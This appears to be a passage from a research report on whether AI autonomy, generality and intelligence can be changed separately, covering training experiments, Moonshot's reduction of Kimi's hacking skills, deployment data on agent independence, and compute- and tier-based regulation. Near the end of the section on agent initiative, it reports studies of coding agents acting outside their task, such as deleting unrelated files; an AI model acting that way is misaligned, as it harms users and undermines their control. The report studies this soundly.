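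The model's underlying abilities may be less separate than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that small mismatches in how a model writes its tool calls can invalidate a whole run, so the model may have scored 0% partly because it never learned the format. The agent-only model might likewise have learned from short turns to think too briefly for mathematics, even if it could solve the problems given more time. The version trained on both typically wrote about 13,000 tokens (pieces of words) for an AIME problem but only 210 per turn when repairing software.

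Small models on the market show the same pattern. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B scored higher than Qwen3.5-2B on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 (92% against 68%) but solved fewer of the software repair problems in SWE-bench (0.6% against 15.6%).

Training on the agent data also improved a specific ability in MobileLLM-R2, repairing software unaided, which is much narrower than a general ability to work alone. After further training, the finished model solved 30.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, about twice as many as any other small model in the comparison. On Terminal-Bench, which requires other kinds of command-line work, it solved 5.2%, barely more than Qwen3.5-2B's 4.1%.

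Agent training seems to interfere less with other abilities in larger models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon in stages and tested it after each one. The general agent stage used about 2,000 tasks in simulated services, such as making a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, and a program checked whether the service's records were correct afterwards. A later stage used command-line and programming tasks. The table shows the change in test scores, in points, during each stage.

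| Test | General agent stage | Coding agent stage |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many tools) | +7.8 | not reported |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | +9.8 | not reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | not reported | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | not reported | +2.2 |
| GPQA (science) | +3.0 | not reported |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +1.4 | −0.5 |
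| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | +0.5 | −0.2 |

General agent training raised scores most on the tasks it targeted, while other scores stayed level or rose slightly. The coding stage raised scores on ordinary programming as much as on agent work, which fits Thomson's idea that training on one task helps another to the extent that they use the same elements. But this stage was short, and changes of two or three points could be noise. By the end of training, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had returned to its level before the coding stage.

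Chang and colleagues also found some support for mutual reinforcement. Training the model to follow instructions worked better after it had practised reasoning than before, especially for the most complicated instructions. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result from earlier in training. They used ordinary test scores to predict how well a model would use tools after agent training, and programming scores carried the most weight. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if programming skill makes tool use easier to learn.

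The training method matters for agent tasks as much as for mathematics. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks. Imitating successful runs lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, by 6.9 points. A form of reinforcement learning designed to teach critical reasoning raised it by almost two points.

Agent training is less likely to improve a model's knowledge than its other abilities. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compared copies of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on different collections of agent tasks. Most collections improved scores on reasoning tests such as school mathematics, but all of them lowered scores on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. This makes sense, because tasks in a simulated house let a model practise planning but don't teach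 it subjects like chemistry.

Even the ability to work unaided doesn't always carry over from one setting to another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. Most also improved in unfamiliar environments, but 7-billion-parameter models trained in BabyAI, a simple world of rooms and objects, scored an average of 3.2 points lower in other environments after training. Their score on WebShop, the online shopping test, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

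### The same model with different software

Developers can also change what surrounds a model without changing its parameters, which avoids overwriting its skills.

*GSM-Agent* (2025) uses this approach to compare a model's reasoning on mathematics problems that include all the necessary information with its reasoning on similar problems where it has to find the information with tools. In the agent version, the model must also decide what to read, when to check something and how to recover from a dead end. The arithmetic is no harder, so a lower score in that version shows how much these extra decisions reduce performance.

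Better software can raise a model's score substantially. In the comparisons described earlier, it added about 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified and 37 to GPT-6 Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Changing the software around a model is probably the cleanest way to change autonomy as an ability without changing the model's intelligence. A company can also reduce autonomy this way, by removing the tools or the memory. But this changes the product more than the model, and a customer with access to the model can often write the missing software. That is why Aguirre's liability rules take into account how a system would behave after modest modification.

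Giving a model more time to think has broader effects. Longer reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the games when it used the standard software, and it also helps models answer mathematics and science questions. In the addition experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning before each answer also stopped early errors from causing later ones. Longer reasoning therefore tends to raise both intelligence and the capacity for unaided work. But one kind of help can nearly remove the need for another. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well with reasoning turned off.

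### Holding back one ability: the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The training experiments above mostly tried to add an ability. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to hold one back in a model that it says is close to the frontier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, done jointly across hundreds of fields, and reports gains in all of them.

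Hacking ability also rose steadily as this training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model has chosen. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

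| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one Kimi model to the next. The removals prevented 9.5 points of this rise, or about a sixth. That may understate their effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The unfiltered version solved about 9.5 tasks for every one it failed, compared with about 4.3 for the released version, so the removals more than halved the odds of success. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which solved only one task for every two it failed.

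Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the material Moonshot removed. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and recovering from failures over many steps, and ordinary programming practice improves all of these skills. In terms of a bifactor model, removing the security material lowers the narrow factor for hacking, but the score still rises with the general factor. The filters may also have missed some security material, which would make hacking look more dependent on general ability than it is.

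According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what any model can do, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This was a more modest aim than keeping hacking at K3's level, and a reduction of 9.5 points could be enough to meet it. Keeping the score near 33% would have required much more, possibly including removing ordinary programming tasks that customers want the model to be good at.

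To know whether Moonshot changed only the model's hacking ability, we would need the unfiltered version's scores on ordinary programming tests. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so removing the security material can't have done much damage to its programming ability. But all of these figures come from Moonshot, and the hacking test is its own.

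Kimi K3's abilities were uneven before anyone tried to make them so. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests by British and American government institutes in which K3 attacked a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. If those outputs contained little hacking, K3 would have learned programming without learning much hacking. Such a gap can close quickly, since one round of further training raised K3's successor from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's test, even with the security material removed.

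Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it. Moonshot's comparison suggests what a user could gain by putting the security material back, but that user would need suitable data and, because the model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, a great deal of computing power.

### Which properties have moved alone

The next table shows how much each training experiment changed the abilities it targeted and how much it changed other abilities. It leaves out ACPBench because of the problem with answer formats.

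| Change | Targeted tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by reinforcement learning (Huan and colleagues) | +26.2 | +8.4 |
| Mathematics by imitation (Huan and colleagues) | +22.1 | −13.6 |
| Mathematics by reinforcement learning, 1.5-billion model (Hu and colleagues) | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Agent data added to reasoning data (Zhao and colleagues) | +27.0 | −1.0 |
| Reasoning data added to agent data (Zhao and colleagues) | +37.7 | +1.6 |
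| General agent stage (Chang and colleagues) | +8.8 | +1.8 |

The comparison is rough, because ten points on one test aren't equivalent to ten on another. Still, if the deep explanation were right, the two columns should look broadly similar, and scores on the other tests never rose more than about a third as much as scores on the targeted ones in these experiments. That favours the contingent explanation, at least for the later stages of training.

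Moonshot's result gives more support to the deep explanation. Training across hundreds of fields raised by 48 points an ability that the company was trying to hold back. Both results make sense if a small amount of practice mostly teaches the task at hand, while practice on a very wide range of tasks covers nearly everything a new task could require. Thomson's theory predicts this without assuming a single underlying ability.

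Autonomy is the property that developers have most clearly changed on its own. Training on agent data raised scores on one kind of job by 27 points, while mathematics and programming scores barely changed. Better software can produce a similar gain without changing the model. The experiments are weaker evidence about a general capacity to work alone, because MobileLLM-R2 learned to repair software without becoming much better at other command-line work.

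Developers have changed intelligence without changing autonomy or generality within particular fields. The reasoning-only version of MobileLLM-R2 is a small example of a system that solves hard problems but can't act on its own, a combination that many safety proposals recommend. Nobody in these studies raised competence across all fields while keeping the system's ability to work unaided fixed.

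Generality is easy to reduce, since imitation can make a model better at mathematics and worse at most other things. In at least one case, generality has also risen without a noticeable gain in skill. The version of MobileLLM-R2 trained on both kinds of data was broader than either specialist and roughly matched each at its own work. This result covers only two kinds of task, and Zhao and colleagues had to work to keep abilities from competing in such a small model. They added 108 billion tokens of text that connected different subjects, such as explanations of code in plain language, which raised scores by an average of 1.3 points across 19 tests.

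The experiments that isolated agent training used models with 2.5 billion to 106 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A larger model has more room to keep separate skills without overwriting any, so agent training might do less damage to a frontier model's other abilities. A larger model may also be better at applying what it learned in one field to another, so leaving out agent training might be less effective at keeping a frontier model passive.

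## How much independence deployed systems are given

Developers can train a model to work alone, but its users decide how much it may do without approval. Evidence about their decisions comes from records of use, product documents and surveys of people who build agents.

### How long users leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude models. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. Others came from its public API, which customers use to connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic can see API use only as separate tool calls, such as a command or file edit.

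In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause.

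Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they gave it more independence by one measure and less by the other. Instead of checking every step beforehand, they seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

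On the public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. (Both figures are upper bounds, because the software that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none.)

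Customers also gave Claude a lot of independence in easy jobs. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2.

### Whether independence lags behind ability

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than they exercise in practice. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours in METR's tests, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted no more than about 42 minutes.

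These figures alone don't show a gap. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time Claude takes. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it can do almost five hours of human work in 42 minutes. A 50% chance of success is also too low for most people to leave an agent alone with something important, so some of what looks like unused ability may be sensible caution.

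Turn length is a poor measure of independence for other reasons too. One of Anthropic's settings produces text 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing what the user allowed the system to do. A turn may also be short because the task was short.

The mix of users also affects the length of the longest turns. Suppose that 1% of expert users' turns last longer than 45 minutes, other users' turns never do, and nobody changes their habits. If the experts' share of all turns grows from 5% to 10%, the 99.9th percentile will rise to 45 minutes, although nobody has given Claude more freedom. An influx of beginners would lower it. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although Claude presumably didn't become less able to work alone.

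Anthropic also found that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is evidence that people step in less as results improve, but ability and independence rose together, so it doesn't show one lagging behind the other.

A change in August 2026 shows more directly that permission can increase without a new model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check, instead of the user, would review each action by default on most plans, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, gives August 14 as the starting date for new sessions. From that date, a user who kept the default settings gave Claude more independence than before, even with the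 same model.

However, Anthropic made this change because it trusted the check, which it says caught more dangerous commands in testing than human reviewers did. Better safeguards can therefore justify more independence even if the agent hasn't improved.

### Who decides what to do and how to do it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, a difference that a single autonomy rating would not show.

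The user's knowledge also affected how much Claude did between instructions. In a typical session, a prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, much less than the raw difference of 140%. Still, the remaining difference suggests that two people can get quite different amounts of independent work out of similar models.

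More actions don't necessarily mean more permission, since an expert may ask for more work in one clear request. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with Claude as it works. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and agents probably have the most independence there.

### Evidence from other companies' agents

All of those records concern one company's models, and most of the detail comes from one coding product. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents in many industries. Of 60 agents in regular or pilot use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for longer.

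Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 development teams, 17 of which used closed models, mostly the best available. Sixteen teams had their agents follow a workflow that people had set in advance. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it confined the agent to an isolated test environment. The teams said they restricted their agents to get reliable results. This supports the idea of an overhang, although the participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and the survey ended in October 2025.

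The chain model described earlier shows why such limits might loosen as agents improve. Suppose a team accepts up to a 10% chance that its agent will make a mistake before the next human check. If the agent gets 97% of steps right, the team can allow three steps between checks. At 99% it can allow ten, and at 99.9% it can allow 105. The agent's independence would then rise with its ability because the team chose to link the two. A team that tolerated fewer mistakes would give the same agent less independence.

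Product documents show how much the independence of deployed agents varies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agents on a five-level scale that Feng and colleagues had proposed, which ranges from the user directing everything to the user only watching.

| Kind of product | Usual level of independence |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 4 to 5 |
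| Business agents, while someone is designing them | 1 to 2 |
| Business agents, once they are running | 3 to 5 |

Almost all of these products use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so differences between models can't explain much of the pattern. ChatGPT Agent operates at levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for a purchase. HubSpot's Breeze agents also run on OpenAI models, but they can reach level 5 when a change in a company's database triggers them.

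The index is good evidence that companies can give similar models different amounts of independence. But it can't show how strongly independence correlates with generality, because Staufer and colleagues included only agents with at least a moderate degree of both and excluded those limited to a single field. They also relied on public documents rather than testing the agents' behavior.

*How are AI Agents used?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Over 16 months, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, such as running code or controlling a browser, rose from 24% to 65%. More agents can therefore change things outside the conversation. But download counts don't measure whether a person approves each action, so they are better evidence about what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call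 efficacy than about independence.

### When agents ask and when they overstep

A user may give an agent a lot of freedom without knowing how the agent will use it. The agent might stop to ask about an unclear request, guess what the user meant, or do something nobody wanted. There is much less evidence about this kind of initiative than about ability.

In Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The data also don't compare different models.

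*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 tasks with essential information removed or obscured. Each task had three to five such gaps, most of which became apparent only after work began. The model could ask a simulated person questions, but it couldn't find the answers by searching or guessing. These are the results for tasks that involve querying databases.

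| Model | Solved with full information | Gaps it asked about | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 59.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 61.2% | 39.3% |

The four models performed almost equally well when they were told everything they needed, but the share of gaps in the information they asked about ranged from 14% to 61%. The two measures still correlate at 0.94, because the slightly better models asked about far more gaps. A correlation across four models, two of them from the same company, is weak evidence of a general link. Trinh and colleagues also chose tasks that the best models could mostly solve, which makes differences in ability look smaller.

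The link between a model's ability and how often it asks about gaps is weaker on their software tasks. With full information, Gemini solved 84.7% of these tasks and Claude 69.1%, but the two models asked about almost the same share of gaps (36.2% and 34.6%). Claude's share was also far lower than on the database tasks, so a model's readiness to ask can vary with the kind of task.

Training can change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa. It solved more tasks too, but that was almost inevitable, because nobody could solve them without asking questions. Comparing its scores before and after training, when it is given all the information it needs, would show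 whether training had changed its initiative without changing its ability.

Noticing missing information is also partly a skill. *ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which a stronger coding model asks how a list should be sorted, while weaker ones ask about side issues first or make an unsafe assumption. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models 100 freelance software jobs with incomplete instructions and told them to clarify the requirements before starting. The models that understood the requirements better after asking also completed more jobs (correlation 0.89).

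Li and colleagues required every model to ask questions, so this correlation is not evidence that more capable models are more inclined to ask. The design of the test also explains part of the correlation, because better answers from the client make the job easier. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start.

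Agents can also show too much initiative. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents given harmless requests did things outside the task, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code acted outside the task in 17.1% of cases when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none when it did. For the models tested in more than one product, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore considerably change how much initiative an agent takes without changing its abilities.

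The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) rates it acceptable for an agent to propose unrequested work without carrying it out. It rates agents more strictly if they make irreversible changes or never tell the user what they did. If initiative were measured by simply counting unrequested actions, a helpful suggestion would count as much as a deleted backup.

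### Driverless cars

The agents described so far are built on general-purpose language models, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have a great deal of independence but very little generality. They give rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's published safety analyses found that the cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. By that measure, they come close to the 2026 Singapore Consensus's hypothetical example of a system that is autonomous and intelligent but not general.

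But a low crash rate doesn't mean the cars can handle everything a human driver can. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction area, and the cars didn't hit anything there.

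Potter explains that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026. The restriction reduced what the cars were allowed to do without changing how well they could drive. In other states, Waymo suspended freeway rides voluntarily. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

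The regulator imposed the limit because the cars had shown a lack of ability, so permission and ability were connected here too. But the limit applied to where the cars could drive, not how much human help they needed, and they continued to carry passengers on city streets without a driver. A rating of independence should therefore record both where a system is allowed to operate and how closely people supervise it there.

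### The systems that leaderboards leave out

The factor analyses described earlier don't include Waymo's cars, warehouse robots, trading programs or robotic lawn mowers, and neither does the AI Agent Index. The factor analyses also leave out AlphaFold.

Adding such systems could reverse a correlation. Suppose breadth and the capacity for unaided work correlate at 0.8 among language models, and an equal number of narrow systems are on average two standard deviations narrower but two standard deviations better at working unaided in their own field. If the two properties vary just as much among the narrow systems but are uncorrelated there, the correlation across both groups combined is −0.3.

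The figure of 0.8 would still be correct for language models, but it would not describe AI as a whole. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Researchers would need a measure of unaided work that applies to both a car and a chatbot, and METR's measure, human working time, does not suit a taxi that drives all day very well. They would also have to decide whether to count each product once or weight it by its number of users, tasks or rides, and each choice could give a different correlation.

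## What correlated properties mean for risk tiers

Regulators have to deal with the systems that companies bring to them, however the three properties correlate across AI as a whole. Many of these systems will be general-purpose language models, whose abilities mostly rise together. A scheme that sets risk tiers by counting how many of the three properties are strong could then put nearly every system in the top or bottom tier.

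The Future of Life Institute attaches these duties to its tiers.

| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | one | nothing | safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | two | registration with a national authority | official approval of a company assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
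| 3 | three | official approval of a safety and security plan | certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | any number, if training takes more than 10^27 operations or use takes more than 10^20 per second | banned until countries agree to lift the cap | banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

The requirements rise especially sharply from Tier 2 to Tier 3. For Tier 2, the institute envisions rules like those for American nuclear plants, which have to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. For Tier 3, a company would have to prove that its system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. The institute calls neural networks unverifiable, so Tier 3 would be close to a ban on deploying them directly. It hopes that AI systems will soon write programs that come with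 proofs. Instead of a proof, Aguirre's version, published a month later, requires a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays within bounds.

### How correlation empties the middle tiers

Aguirre himself expects a gain in one capability to bring gains in others. To see what this does to the tiers, suppose each property depends on an underlying trait with a bell-shaped distribution, and a system counts as strong if it is above the median. If two traits have a correlation of ρ, the chance that a system is strong in one and weak in the other is arccos(ρ)/π. A system in Tier 1 or 2 has two such mismatches among its three pairs of properties, while a system in Tier 0 or 3 has none. The share of systems in the two middle tiers is therefore

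3/2 × arccos(ρ)/π

| Correlation between traits | Tier 0 | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 15% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The tests that Zhu analysed had an average correlation of 0.79, although they don't directly measure autonomy, generality or intelligence. If these properties were correlated about as strongly, a regulator who rated only one and assumed that the other two matched it would put 69% of systems in the right tier. Rating all three would correct the remaining 31%.

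The share of systems in each tier depends on the cutoffs as much as on the correlation. Suppose the properties are perfectly correlated, but 80% of systems meet the standard for generality, 50% meet the one for intelligence and 20% meet the one for autonomy. Then 30% of systems are only general and another 30% are general and intelligent but not autonomous, so the middle tiers hold 60% of systems. But every autonomous system also has the other two properties, and every intelligent system is general, so a single score with three cutoffs would produce the same tiers.

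The institute's own ratings of language models follow this pattern. The institute rates GPT-3 and GPT-4 as general only, o3 as general and intelligent, and agents built on later models as having all three properties. So finding many systems in the middle tier is weak evidence that the properties are separate. Systems that don't follow this order, such as AlphaFold and driverless cars, are much better evidence, and nearly all of them are narrow.

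Testing errors can also put systems in the middle tiers. Even if the three properties were one trait, independent test errors that lowered the correlations between scores to 0.8 would put about 31% of systems in Tiers 1 and 2. If a regulator rates each property correctly 90% of the time, a system that is strong in all three is rated strong in all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Under the institute's rules, such an error would mean the system needed a risk assessment instead of a mathematical proof.

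### Three kinds of system in late 2026

The next table applies the institute's definitions to AlphaFold, a driverless car and a general agent such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Car with nobody supervising | yes | no | disputable | 1 or 2 |
| Same car with a supervising driver | no | no | disputable | 0 or 1 |
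| General agent that acts without approval | probably | yes | probably | most likely 3 |
| Same model, answering questions only | depends on the definition | yes | probably | most likely 2 or 3 |

AlphaFold is easy to classify, but even its tier depends on how people use it. If a laboratory let it choose, order and test proteins without approval, the combined system would arguably have strong autonomy and move to Tier 2.

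Whether Waymo's cars meet the standard for intelligence is hard to judge, because it depends on what counts as expert driving. They are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that they do. But some of them drove into a closed construction area, which a professional driver would be expected to avoid. Putting a supervising driver in every car would lower the tier, but California's freeway ban wouldn't, because the cars still drive through cities with nobody at the wheel. A substantial restriction on what a system may do can therefore leave its tier unchanged.

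The general agent is harder to rate. By precedent, it should count as intelligent, since the institute gave o3 that rating in early 2025 and the newer models are much better. But Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The agent's autonomy is also debatable. METR couldn't find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 on its hardest software tasks, while OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. The definitions don't specify a success rate or task length, so a regulator would have to choose both.

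If the company takes away the agent's tools, the agent's tier depends on which version of the scheme is used. Under the institute's wording, the model can no longer act, so it loses a strong property and drops a tier. Under Aguirre's wider test, it would probably stay in Tier 3, because a customer could easily reconnect the tools.

Counting properties can also miss danger that comes from the subject a system is good at. A narrow, passive system with expert ability in virology would be in Tier 1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre acknowledges this in a footnote and says such a system should probably go in a higher tier.

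### Training compute as a single threshold

If autonomy, generality and intelligence mostly rise together, a regulator could set a threshold on a single quantity. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Aguirre calls compute a blunt tool because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He still wants a compute cap as a backstop, because officials can measure compute and only a few companies make the specialised chips.

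A fixed compute cap allows more capable models each year because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Aguirre cites an estimate from image recognition that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^27 operations would take 10^26 about two and a half years later. He accepts that the cap might have to come down, or that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure.

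Anthropic's models suggest that this is already a problem. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes a social media post in which Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that the company confirmed this includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a system could have all three properties while using less than a tenth of the compute that would trigger the institute's ban.

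The conflict is sharper in Aguirre's liability rules. His safe harbors from strict liability (which applies even when a developer isn't at fault) also cover any model below a compute threshold, which he sets at no more than a tenth of the cap. If lawmakers chose exactly a tenth, or 10^26 operations, most of Anthropic's 2026 models could qualify by that measure, however many of the three properties they have strongly, though they would also have to stay below a limit on computing speed in use. But a passive model with one strong property and 2 × 10^27 training operations would be illegal because it exceeds the cap of 10^27.

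Aguirre's way of counting compute would close part of this gap. He includes the preparation of training data and, if a model learned from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training. Anthropic's totals might be higher by that method. A reply to backslashN also points out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. Even so, backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may soon fail, because smaller clusters will be enough to train dangerous models.

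### Capability indices

A threshold on a capability index would avoid this problem because the index measures what a model can do, however little compute went into it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the institute's rules require registration for Tier 2 and approval of a safety plan for Tier 3 before training starts. The rules therefore depend on forecasts, and compute is one of the main inputs developers use to make those forecasts.

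Forecasts can also be wrong by a lot. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article, gives scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, read from a graph of Anthropic's own index. The models came out two months apart, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A regulator who had set a limit at 156 and expected the old trend to continue would have predicted that the next model would score almost exactly 156, about five points below its actual score.

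Another weakness is that scores depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic calculates its index partly from internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Two models with the same score can also have different strengths, as the gaps between Epoch's mathematics and software indices show.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes a different single measure. Pachocki argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. This is close to what Epoch AI calls a deep world, in which one underlying ability determines performance on many different tasks.

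Before each token (a word or piece of a word), a model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

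overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,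 also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

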